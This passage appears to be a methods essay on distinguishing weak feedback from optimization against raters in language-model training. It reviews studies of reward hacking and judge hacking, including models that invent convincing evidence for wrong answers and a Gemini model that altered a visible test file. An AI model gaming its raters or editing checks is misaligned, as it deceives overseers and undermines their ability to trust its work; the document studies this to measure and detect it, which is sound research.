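*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows how common this mistake could be in the social sciences. In one of the paper's simulations, ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools both rise on hot days and have no other connection. Across 120 days, the correlation between them was 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to about zero, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. The ratings had a reliability of 0.4, so 40% of their variation reflected the real temperature and the rest was noise. When Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times, the correlation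 adjusted for these ratings was statistically significant 92% of the time.

They also calculated how often researchers would find a significant association after adjustment when none exists, which should happen 5% of the time. With a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, it happens 9% of the time in a study of 300 people with moderately strong correlations, and 25% of the time in a study of 30,000 people with much weaker correlations. A large benchmark with a fairly good difficulty score could easily produce false positives at a similarly high rate.

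Researchers can correct for noise in the difficulty scores if they know how much there is. Of the 1,000 hard-to-check items in the table, 320 have the label "easy". If *E* of them are truly easy and 20% of labels are wrong, then 0.8*E* + 0.2(1,000 − *E*) = 320, so *E* is 200, as in the original table. The same calculation for the errors recovers the rest of that table and an odds ratio of 1. But a researcher who assumed that 10% of labels were wrong would get an odds ratio of 2.0, and one who assumed 15% would get 1.6.

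Westfall and Yarkoni therefore recommend repeating the analysis with a range of assumed reliabilities when there is only one measure. If there are several measures of difficulty, such as failure rates from students and from two unrelated reference models, structural equation modelling can estimate how noisy each one is from how well they agree. The standard method assumes that the measures' errors are unrelated. If an item is misleadingly easy for all the reference models, their failure rates will agree and look more reliable than they are.

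### How strong would a leftover confounder have to be?

Even with correct labels, some items in a band are harder than others. In the second example, suppose each band contains an easier and a harder kind of item. The model gets 5% of the easier kind and 20% of the harder kind wrong in the easy band, and 40% and 70% in the hard band. If the harder kind makes up a third of the easy-to-check items and two-thirds of the hard-to-check ones, the error rates come out at exactly 10% and 15% in the easy band, and 50% and 60% in the hard band. The remaining odds ratio of 1.5 would then be entirely due to difficulty.

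Nobody can rule out every such possibility, but a sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a leftover confounder would have to be to explain the result. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a limit that applies to any confounder. Suppose a feature is *A* times as common among hard-to-check items as among the others, and makes errors *B* times as likely. By itself, it can multiply the error rate on hard-to-check items, relative to the rate on the others, by at most

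*AB*/(*A* + *B* − 1).

In the first table, hard items are four times as common among the hard-to-check items as among the rest, and the model gets hard items wrong five times as often as easy ones. Difficulty alone could therefore make the error rate on hard-to-check items at most (4 × 5)/(4 + 5 − 1) = 2.5 times the rate on the others. The actual ratio of the pooled error rates, 42% to 18%, is 2.3.

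Researchers often summarise the limit as an E-value, the smallest value that would be enough if *A* and *B* were equal. Inoue and colleagues give the formula as *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1)), where *R* is the ratio of the two error rates after adjustment. For the second example, Mantel and Haenszel's method gives an *R* of 1.25, so the E-value is 1.8. A leftover feature could therefore explain the result if it were 1.8 times as common among hard-to-check items and made errors 1.8 times as likely. The lower end of the confidence interval is about 1.09, which gives an E-value of only 1.4.

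An E-value is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Inoue and colleagues give an example using data on 1,461 American adults, in which people with low incomes were 1.27 times as likely to die during the follow-up, which gives an E-value of 1.86. They also used a regression method to compare possible confounders with sex, which they had measured, and found that even a confounder three times as strong as sex would not have removed the association with income.

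In the second example, difficulty's own two ratios are at least 4 and 5, so a leftover part of difficulty less than half as strong could explain the remaining association. A result of this size is therefore weak evidence unless the difficulty scores are very good. However, the E-value describes the worst case. A feature that occurred in 54% of the hard-to-check items and 30% of the others, and made errors 1.8 times as likely, would produce a ratio of only about 1.15.

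### How weak feedback leaves errors behind

If the association remains after stratifying or matching on accurate difficulty scores, with good overlap and an E-value too high for any plausible confounder to explain it away, then how well raters can check answers probably does affect how often the model is wrong. But this may be because the model learned less where its feedback was poor, without learning anything about its raters' weaknesses.

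In a common kind of training, the model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If half of the attempts at a problem are correct, a good checker might accept 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, or 50% overall. Correct attempts then score 40 points above the average, and wrong ones 40 points below. A poor checker might accept 90% of the correct attempts and 60% of the wrong ones, or 75% overall, so correct attempts score only 15 points above the average and wrong ones 15 below. Training still favours correct answers, but only three-eighths as strongly.

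*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of training with imperfect automatic checkers, concludes that random checking errors mostly slow learning down. Training usually stops after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning leaves a lasting gap. Many developers also penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. A weak training signal may not overcome this penalty as a strong one can, so the model stays closer to its original behaviour on badly checked problems. Developers may also exclude from training any problems that nobody can check. The model then improves on those problems only if what it learns from the rest of its training carries over, and only to that extent.

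A checker that accepts only 40% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones gives the same weak signal as the poor checker above. AI raters often behave roughly this way on hard problems, rejecting many correct answers. A model could therefore do badly on such problems even though its raters approve very few wrong answers.

Estimates of this effect's size vary. Plesner and colleagues also trained a model on programming problems with 25 combinations of false approvals and false rejections, running nearly every combination only once. The best score was 0.892 when both rates were 5% and 0.869 when both were 30%, so cutting the signal by more than half lowered the best score by only 0.023. Among the results that Gupta and Joshi collected, one model reached 72% on a mathematics test when training reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without reversals. Another model's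 performance collapsed when 30% were reversed. Weak feedback may therefore account for a few percentage points in one model and far more in another.

Raters' errors are rarely random, though. A set of tests that misses a bug will miss it every time, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies such persistent errors. The poor checker from the earlier example accepts 60% of wrong attempts on average. Suppose half of the wrong attempts contain an error it always misses and half contain one it misses 20% of the time. Correct attempts still score 15 points above the group's average of 75%, but attempts with the error it always misses score 25 points above it, so training favours that error even more than correct answers. The overall signal is as strong as before, but training now optimizes against the checker.

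Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing a particular trigger. When the trigger was "python", only 0.6% of answers were correct at the end of training, compared with 85.6% when the checker was accurate. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

### Telling weak feedback from optimization

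Both explanations predict more errors on badly checked items of equal difficulty, so counting errors can't separate them. It helps to know which kinds of error remain. Take the 800 items in the second example that are hard to solve and hard to check, of which the trained model gets 480 wrong. Suppose it got 640 wrong before training, half of them in ways that raters would have accepted:

| | Before training | After weak feedback | After optimization |
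|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that raters would accept | 320 | 240 | 400 |
| Errors that raters would catch | 320 | 240 | 80 |
| All errors | 640 | 480 | 480 |
| False approval rate | 50% | 50% | 83% |

The odds ratio is 1.5 after training with either weak feedback or optimization. Weak feedback removes too few errors, but it removes those that raters catch and those they accept at the same rate, so the false approval rate stays the same. Optimization removes errors that raters catch and adds errors that they accept, so the false approval rate rises. A researcher can measure this change by having the same raters judge wrong answers from before and after training, without telling them which are which.

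The two explanations can be hard to tell apart. If the errors that raters accept had stayed at 320 while the others fell to 160, the false approval rate would have risen to 67%. One could describe this as weak feedback about one kind of error, or as mild optimization. An increase in the number of accepted errors is clearer evidence of optimization, because weak feedback alone would not lead the model to make more of them. Greater capability can also make errors harder to catch, so the comparison needs a reference model about as capable as the trained one.

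*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of this kind, from three AI raters. The raters first judged answers without seeing the model's reasoning, which let the researchers sort the answers by how hard they were to check. The raters then judged the same answers again after seeing the reasoning. They now rejected 72% of the wrong answers to school mathematics problems they had first accepted when the model, Tulu3.1-8B, had been trained only on example answers, and 60% after it had also been trained on preferences between answers. Weak feedback wouldn't be expected to cause this fall. But the two versions of the model may have failed on different questions, and the training did not use these raters' judgments, so the result may reflect a generally more fluent style.

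Another test compares items where raters reject correct answers with items where they accept wrong ones. If weak feedback causes the model's extra errors, they should appear on both kinds of item, whereas if optimization causes them, they should appear mainly where raters accept wrong answers. The test is only approximate, because false approvals can do more harm even when there is nothing to exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that when Rad and colleagues added random checking errors of equal overall strength, their model scored 16.0 if most were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false approvals, compared with 20.8 without any added errors.

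Optimization should also make the surviving errors more alike, since a trick that works on many problems earns more reward than one that works on only one. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that models exploited a checker's mistakes more when the same mistake applied to more prompts. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, so nothing learned on one prompt could affect another. Under weak feedback, the remaining errors should instead look much like those the model made before training.

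Finally, a researcher can track approval and correctness as training continues. If feedback is weak but still favours correct answers, the two should together rise slowly, or level off if a penalty holds the model back. If the model is exploiting its raters, approval can keep rising after correctness has stalled. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where a model learned to satisfy an automatic checker for logic puzzles without working out the underlying rules. The checker's score and the true score began to diverge after about 250 training steps.

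## What does comparing two models on the same items add?

Stratifying and matching are only as good as the difficulty scores they use, but a same-item comparison doesn't need scores. A researcher gives the same items to a model before and after it is trained on approval, then compares how often raters accept each version's wrong answers. Whatever makes an item hard, measured or not, is then the same for both versions.

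Suppose both versions get the same 200 items wrong, and raters judge all 400 answers:

| | Raters accept the later model's answer | Raters reject the later model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raters accept the earlier model's answer | 40 items | 30 items |
| Raters reject the earlier model's answer | 60 items | 70 items |

Raters accept 70 of the earlier model's wrong answers (35%) and 100 of the later model's (50%). McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the difference. It ignores the 110 items on which both answers got the same verdict. If training had made no difference, the other 90 would split about evenly, like coin tosses. With *b* items on which raters accept only the later model's answer and *c* on which they accept only the earlier model's, the test statistic is

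(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = (60 − 30)²/90 = 10.

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 0.2% of the time.

Statisticians have traditionally recommended an exact version of McNemar's test for small samples. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that version too cautious. It recommends a "mid-*p*" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and kept the false positive rate below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios tested. In one medical example, 16 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other, which gives a *p*-value of 0.053 with the exact version and 0.035 with the mid-*p* version.

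Fagerland and colleagues also note that McNemar's statistic equals the Mantel–Haenszel statistic when each pair has its own table. Each item is in effect its own difficulty band, and the odds ratio is 60/30, or 2.

### How much precision pairing adds

The two acceptance rates alone, 35% and 50%, don't determine how strong the evidence is. Suppose raters still accept 70 and 100 answers, but give different verdicts on only 40 items, accepting only the later model's answer on 35 and only the earlier model's on 5. The statistic is then 22.5 instead of 10. When two models' results tend to rise and fall together across items, much of the variation cancels out in the difference between them:

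Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls comparing two models on the same items a "free" reduction in variance, because even unrelated models tend to agree on which questions are easy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends this pairing as a general practice. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, across 40 pairs of models, an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired test to detect a difference in accuracy.

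Verdicts on wrong answers may agree less than that. Pairing reduces the number of items needed by a fraction of about *ρ*, the correlation between the two sets of results. The reduction is 63% in the version with 40 differing verdicts but only 10% in the version with 90. Even when pairing adds little precision, it still removes confounding by item difficulty.

### A separate term for each item

Regression extends the comparison to more than two answers per item. Let *p* be the chance that a rater accepts a wrong answer to item *i*. Then

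ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α*ᵢ + *βm*,

where *m* is 0 for the earlier model and 1 for the later one. The term *α*ᵢ can take any value, so it absorbs everything about the item that affects both models' answers equally. It leaves *β* intact, because *β* compares two models on the same item.

Fitting this formula in the ordinary way gives the wrong answer when each item has only two verdicts, because each new item adds a term that must be estimated from those two verdicts alone. In the example, it gives an odds ratio of 4, the square of the correct value. Conditional logistic regression avoids the problem by not estimating the item terms. It uses only the items on which raters accepted exactly one answer, compares how often each model's answer was the one accepted, and gives an odds ratio of 2, as McNemar's pairs do.

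A researcher can also test whether false approvals increase more on items that are hard to check. Let *h* be 1 for these items and 0 for the rest. The item terms absorb *h* but not the product *mh*, which adds a second effect of training on hard-to-check items only. Suppose the 90 differing verdicts split 15 to 15 on the easy-to-check items and 45 to 15 on the hard-to-check ones. The odds ratio is then 1 for the easy-to-check items and 3 for the hard-to-check ones, so the whole increase comes from the hard-to-check items.

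The same formula works with the model's errors as the outcome instead of the raters' verdicts. The product term then measures whether training reduced errors less on badly checked items. This doesn't require showing that those items were as easy to solve as the others.

### Restricting the comparison to items both models get wrong

Raters can falsely approve an answer only if it is wrong, so the two models' false approvals can be compared only on items that both get wrong. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* describes a similar problem in medical research, where patients who have died have no quality of life to measure. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* warns that comparing the survivors in each group can make a treatment look harmful if it keeps frail patients alive.

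Two models can both attempt every item, so we can compare their false approval rates on only the items that both get wrong. This prevents the rate from rising merely because a better model's remaining errors are mostly on hard items. A fair comparison of quality of life under two treatments would similarly include only patients who would survive under either one. But *Statistical methods and graphical displays of quality of life with survival outcomes* notes that nobody can tell who those patients are, because each patient gets just one treatment.

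Restricting the comparison to items that both models get wrong skews it toward hard items. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard. The earlier model gets 20% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones wrong, and the later model gets 10% and 50% wrong. If the two models' errors are independent within each kind, both fail on 2% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones. Hard items then make up 94% of the comparison, so it would provide almost no information about errors on easy items.

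The restriction also discards any item that the earlier model got right and the later model got wrong. This is a serious loss, since training on approval could replace a correct answer that raters find hard to follow with a wrong one that they like. Here is the first example again, now as part of a set of 500 items:

| | Items | Earlier model's wrong answers that raters accept | Later model's wrong answers that raters accept |
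|---|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 200 | 70 (35%) | 100 (50%) |
| Only the earlier model wrong | 100 | 20 (20%) | None to judge |
| Only the later model wrong | 40 | None to judge | 32 (80%) |
| All wrong answers | | 90 of 300 (30%) | 132 of 240 (55%) |

On the items both models get wrong, the false approval rate rises by 15 percentage points. That figure leaves out the 40 items only the later model gets wrong, whose errors raters accept 80% of the time. The overall increase of 25 points includes those items, but it also reflects the changing mix of items. A study should therefore report the two groups separately, with the number of items in each.

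Raters may have accepted 80% of the later model's wrong answers because those 40 items are hard to check. To find out, the researcher can rerun the earlier model on the same items until it produces some wrong answers, and give those to raters as well. If raters accept about 80% of these too, the difficulty of the items explains the rate. If they accept 30%, the later model's errors are more convincing than the earlier model's.

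Some of the new errors may also be due to chance. If a model gets each of 160 items wrong half the time, a second run of the same model will produce about 40 errors on items it got right the first time. Running the earlier model twice shows how many new errors to expect without any training.

### Separating optimization from greater capability

A same-item comparison controls for the item but not for the model's ability. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that a strong model's errors can be much harder to catch than a weak model's on the same problems, even without any training against the rater. If training on approval also makes a model more capable, subtler errors could explain some or all of the 15-point increase.

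To estimate how much of the rise in accepted wrong answers comes from greater capability, a researcher can train a third model. It starts from the same earlier model and goes through the same training, except that it is rewarded for answers that are actually correct. In the example with 500 items, accuracy rises from 40% to 52% during training on approval, so the researcher would save the third model when it also reaches 52%. Suppose that, on the items all three models get wrong, raters accept 35% of the earlier model's answers, 41% of the third model's and 50% of the approval-trained model's. Greater capability then plausibly accounts for 6 of the 15 percentage points, and the other 9 need a different explanation, such as optimization against raters.

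The two trained models are equally accurate but may differ in other ways. Rewarding correct final answers does nothing to improve the explanations around them, so raters may reject the third model's errors because its explanations are poorly written. Part of the 9 points could then come from the other trained model's generally clearer writing rather than from exploiting the raters' particular weaknesses. In their experiment with human raters, Wen and colleagues used both a model trained on true correctness and the restriction to items both models get wrong.

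If training a model on approval doesn't raise its accuracy, an earlier version of the model can serve as the baseline for capability. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded solutions that an AI judge rated as likely to be correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the official answer. None of the 12 combinations of model and judge raised average accuracy on 200 test problems by more than 4 percentage points, and several lowered it considerably.

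In one combination, a model with 0.5 billion parameters trained against a judge with 3 billion. After 150 steps, its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%. These totals show that the false approval rate rose. Before training, the judge accepted at most 85% (57/67) of the wrong answers. Afterwards it accepted at least 88% (66/75), even if it accepted every correct answer. The actual increase was probably much larger, since the rate on answers produced during training rose from 27% to 86%. A gain in capability can't easily explain this, because the model became less accurate.

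But whether accuracy has changed can depend on how the model produces its answers. Wang measured test accuracy with the models always choosing the most likely next word. When the models instead picked words at random according to their probabilities, as they did in training, accuracy rose by 13 and 23 points in two combinations within 50 steps. Training had made the models give their most likely answers more consistently, without clearly improving those answers. A researcher should therefore measure accuracy and false approvals on answers produced in the same way.

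Wang also repeated the training with a reward for true correctness. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points, so the method could improve it when the reward was accurate. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. Wang did not measure how often the judges accepted these models' wrong answers, so we don't know from this experiment whether training on true correctness also makes errors more convincing.

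### Raters that the training never targeted

Another way to separate the explanations is to show the same wrong answers to a rater that had no part in the training. If the errors have become subtler in general, the new rater should miss more of them too, but if they exploit weaknesses of the original rater, a new rater with different weaknesses should still catch them.

Wang gave wrong answers that had fooled the training judges to a judge from another model family, Llama, and measured the increase in false approvals as a share of the largest possible increase. For models trained against the smallest judge, this share was about 97% with that judge and 5% or less with the Llama judge, so those errors were largely specific to the training judge. Errors that fooled two larger training judges partly carried over to the Llama judge, with shares from 7% to 36%. However, in a check of 300 accepted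 answers marked as wrong, 17 were actually correct, mostly from a model trained against the largest of these training judges.

Partial carry-over is hard to interpret because different raters can share a weakness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. An AI rater checked each answer against a list of criteria, such as facts it should mention. The stronger of two raters in the experiment, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly credited about a seventh as many criteria as the weaker one, GPT-4o-mini. But both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, such as crediting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. A second rater with such weaknesses would also miss errors that training had encouraged, so the comparison would make the effect of optimization look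 like the effect of subtler errors.

The same experiment used a panel of three stronger models that took no part in training. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the model answer the same 300 questions per subject, and the panel checked the criteria that the training rater had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini as the training rater, the share of these criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

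Since the questions stayed the same, their difficulty can't explain the increase. But the false share can also rise because genuine improvements run out. If a model gains 60 real and 40 false credits at first, and 20 real and 40 false ones later, the false share rises from 40% to 67% even though the number of false credits is the same. The result is more convincing because the weaker rater's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained against the weaker rater also lost a quarter of its earlier gain, so greater capability is unlikely to explain the later part of the divergence.

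*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar measure, the gap between the scores of the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. A fixed bias in either judge can't widen this gap, because it shifts that judge's scores by the same amount at every stage of training. A gain in capability still could, because subtler errors may escape a weak judge more often than a strong one. It would therefore help to apply the same two judges to a model trained on true correctness.

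Programming allows a cleaner comparison because a researcher can randomly choose which of a problem's tests to use in training and which to hold back. Before training, wrong programs should pass both sets about equally often. Greater capability should raise both pass rates by about the same amount, so if wrong programs pass the training tests more often than the held-back ones after training, the model has probably learned to satisfy the training tests in particular. The gap will understate the effect if the model has learned to pass simple tests in general, because it will then also pass the simple held-back tests.

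Hidden tests also have limits. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting models that cheat on programming tasks, is based on the idea that a cheating solution should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. But in one case, a Gemini model altered the visible test file and its program still passed the hidden tests. Failing a hidden test doesn't prove cheating either, because an honest program can contain a bug that the visible tests don't reveal.

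### Practical points about raters and sampling

A rater who has already judged one answer to an item may recognise the same mistake in the next, so different raters should judge the two models' answers to each item. Assigning answers to raters at random keeps the comparison fair, especially if each rater gets about the same number of answers from each model, so that lenient and severe raters affect both equally.

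Raters also must not know which model wrote an answer, or they may judge the model's reputation along with the answer. Hiding the name may not be enough, because a rater who sees dozens of answers could learn to recognise a model's habits. When Wang trained models against one of the Llama judges, for example, the models changed how they introduced their final answers. Rewriting all answers in one format would hide such habits, but it could also remove something a model had learned to do to win approval. A researcher could run the comparison with and without rewriting on part of the data.

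The 200 items are a sample of the items someone could have chosen, and the raters are a sample too. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, explains that if an analysis treats only the raters as a sample, its conclusions may hold only for those particular items, and vice versa.

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, notes that the common practice of running one analysis by item and another by rater fails to keep false positives at the intended rate. A single regression with random terms for both items and raters is better. It should also let the effect of training vary across both, because some raters may be much more susceptible than others to the later model's style.

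Ignoring this variation can make a large study look more precise than it is. Suppose the increase in false approvals has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between raters and 30 between items. Ten raters and 200 items then give a standard error of √(10²/10 + 30²/200), or 3.8 points, before counting the randomness in single verdicts. Using 2,000 items would reduce it only to 3.2 points, while using 40 raters with 200 items would reduce it to 2.6.

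Results also vary between training runs. Wang trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model against a 7-billion-parameter judge four times. In three runs, the false approval rate had risen halfway from its starting value to its highest possible value after 51, 88 and 90 steps. In the fourth, it had not risen that far after 150. Comparing one model before and after a single run can therefore give a very precise measurement of that run but a poor estimate of what the same training usually does.

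## Does the main experiment on human raters rule out difficulty?

The best-known evidence that training on approval makes errors harder for people to catch comes from a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Raters judged two versions of a model on the same items, one from before the training and one from after it, so item difficulty can't explain the rise in false approvals. But critics later found that in the reading half of the experiment, the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so we can't assume that ordinary training has the same effect.

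### The tasks, the rewards and the raters

The reading task used QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. For each question, the model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. The programming task used APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests.

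Wen and colleagues taught two small models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, to imitate example answers, then trained them by reinforcement learning. For reading, they tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on arguments about reading questions, and a general one, trained on 38,716 comparisons in which users of the website Chatbot Arena chose the better of two answers.

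For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitates a rater who tries a couple of simple inputs. The reward correlated with the raters' actual verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters. True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

None of these rewards came directly from the people who later judged the answers, so whatever the models learned could raise the false approval rate only if it also worked on new raters.

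Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to the reading task. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. The researchers had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, but after a trial round they dropped those who did poorly, cheated or blindly agreed with the model. Raters chose one of five levels of confidence that an answer was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct verdicts, never judged the same item twice and didn't know which version of the model had written an answer.

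Each comparison used 250 items. Both versions were right on about 100 of them, both were wrong on about 100, and only one was right on the other 50. For the overall figures, Wen and colleagues reweighted the verdicts to restore the natural proportions.

### How much more often raters approved wrong answers

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
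| False approval rate on items both versions got wrong | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Mistaken verdicts of either kind, all items | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Change in approval, all items | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three comparisons, so better answers can't explain the extra approvals. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points and mistaken verdicts rose by 14.4, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs.

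With the task-specific reward, mistaken verdicts rose by 15.6 points but approval rose by only 6.0, so raters must also have approved fewer correct answers. They ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than chance. They were also more confident in their mistakes after the model was trained. In reading, they more often gave wrong answers full confidence, while in programming the increase was mainly at the 75% level.

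With about 100 items, the standard error of the difference between two such rates is around 7 points, even without the extra precision from pairing. The rises of 18 to 24 points are therefore unlikely to come from the choice of items alone. The small number of raters is a greater worry in programming, where a paired test on the raters' error rates gave a *p*-value of 0.049, compared with 0.003 in each reading comparison. The study also describes only one trained model per reward, so it doesn't show how much the effect varies between training runs.

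### Careless raters and greater capability

Both versions answered the same items, so a harder set of items can't explain the rise in the false approval rate. Wen and colleagues also checked whether raters had put less effort into judging the trained models. In programming, raters spent slightly longer on the trained version's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. In reading, they used the full three minutes for both versions. The reading result is weaker evidence, because raters who want more time than the limit allows will use all three minutes for either version.

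A general gain in capability is also an unlikely explanation, since accuracy barely changed. To test the effect of the reward, Wen and colleagues trained more models, rewarding only correct answers or programs that passed every test. Raters judged these models on 160 of the 250 items. Accuracy increased, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false approval rate increased much less than after training on the imperfect rewards. If greater capability were the main cause, these more accurate models should have produced the larger increase.

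The reading half of this control rewarded only final answers, which usually leaves the arguments poor. Raters often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure", which kept the false approval rate down because "unsure" doesn't count as approval. The programming half is more informative because the programs had no accompanying arguments. Raters who judged these programs became more confident, and their confidence matched the programs' correctness better.

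### Wrong programs that passed the raters' tests

Raters usually wrote three to five tests for the trained model's programs, and in the cases that Wen and colleagues present, wrong programs passed all of them. Wrong programs from the earlier version typically failed the first test a rater tried. The trained model had never seen the raters' tests, but it was rewarded for passing two easy tests that were probably similar, which may explain the difference.

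In one pair of wrong programs for the same problem, the earlier version's program passed 58.1% of the full set of tests and the trained version's only 32.6%. A rater reading the earlier version's program noticed that it left out a condition. The trained version's program had nested conditions that were hard to follow, so the rater relied on three tests. It passed all three, and the rater missed the error even though this program did worse on the full set.

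Other pairs are less clear. In one, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full tests and the earlier program passed none. Both count as wrong, so a rater who approves the trained model's program is still mistaken, but part of the rise in false approvals may come from programs that got better at easy cases. The control suggests that this isn't the main cause. A model trained to pass every test should also handle more easy cases, yet raters approved its wrong programs less often.

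Among the incorrect programs, those from the trained version had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to check by reading. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list, but removing such a mistake doesn't improve a program if the rest of it doesn't work.

On the reading task, the earlier version sometimes argued for one option and then switched to the other. The trained version argued consistently for its wrong answer, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing. Zhou, Xu and colleagues saw a similar difference between weak and strong models, but their more consistent model was also more accurate, whereas here accuracy did not change.

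### A story the model could hardly see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had wanted to build on the experiment but found serious problems in its code. During training, the program cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that 86% to 88% of them lacked enough information to settle the questions. GPT-4o's judgment is probably reliable, since it chose the correct answer at least 92% of the time when it had the full story.

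A model that correctly answered every question it could settle and guessed the rest would score only about 57%. According to the critics, the original model scored about 52% before training with the general reward and 50% after, so it did little more than guess both times.

The reward models had even less information, because they never saw the story. They received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. They probably scored correct and wrong answers about equally, which would leave almost nothing to push the model towards correct answers. Arguments that sounded right would still have scored better than those that didn't.

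When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, and the starting model that Wen and colleagues published chose B for 88.5% of the questions. Such a model's errors depend mostly on whether the correct answer is labelled A or B, which has nothing to do with how hard the question is. If the models that raters judged had the same bias, the difficulty of solving a question would have had very little influence on which ones they got wrong.

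According to the critics, Wen and colleagues regard the limited information as a deliberate part of the design, because real raters also work under that constraint. Wen pointed to earlier research in which the judges couldn't see the whole story. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other sources of information, and that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions the restrictions.

The defence has some merit, because few people can read 3,700 words in three minutes, and a rater in a hurry may well judge an argument by how it sounds. But a rater with the passage can still look up a suspicious quotation, which the reward models couldn't do. The defence also doesn't explain why the model being trained should see only a tenth of the story.

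The problems in programming were milder. The training code cut off the problem description in roughly 30% to 35% of cases, and it limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, which could also explain why the trained model's programs were hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### What changed after the repairs

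Chandna and colleagues first reran the reading experiment with the general reward, largely as Wen and colleagues had set it up. The reward rose during training while accuracy fell somewhat, as in the original. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, replacing Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B so that the model could take in longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and gave the reward model more detailed instructions. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it.

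Because several things had changed at once, they ran a further test with the new model and instructions but the old restrictions on the story:

| | Accuracy during training | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup | Fell somewhat | Yes |
| Newer model and instructions, restricted story | Stayed near chance | No |
| Newer model and instructions, full story | Rose from 49% to 72% | No |

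The last two rows show that access to the story made a large difference to accuracy. But the reward hacking had already disappeared in the second row, where the restrictions were still in place. Chandna and colleagues attribute the hacking entirely to the missing information, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. The restrictions may have been necessary for the hacking, but they weren't enough to cause it with the newer model and instructions. The critics did not test whether the new model or the new instructions made the difference, and each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days.

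Chandna and colleagues' measure of reward hacking also differs from the false approval rate. They looked for rising reward together with falling accuracy, but wrong answers can become more convincing while accuracy stays level or rises. In the repaired experiment, 28% of the answers were still wrong at the end, and these may have been harder to catch than the errors from before training. This is unknown because they did not repeat the human study.

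### The same questions, but unusual training

The critique doesn't weaken the argument about difficulty. Missing parts of the story affected what the model could learn, but raters still judged wrong answers to the same questions from both versions of the model. The answers had changed in some way, and the training is by far the most likely reason.

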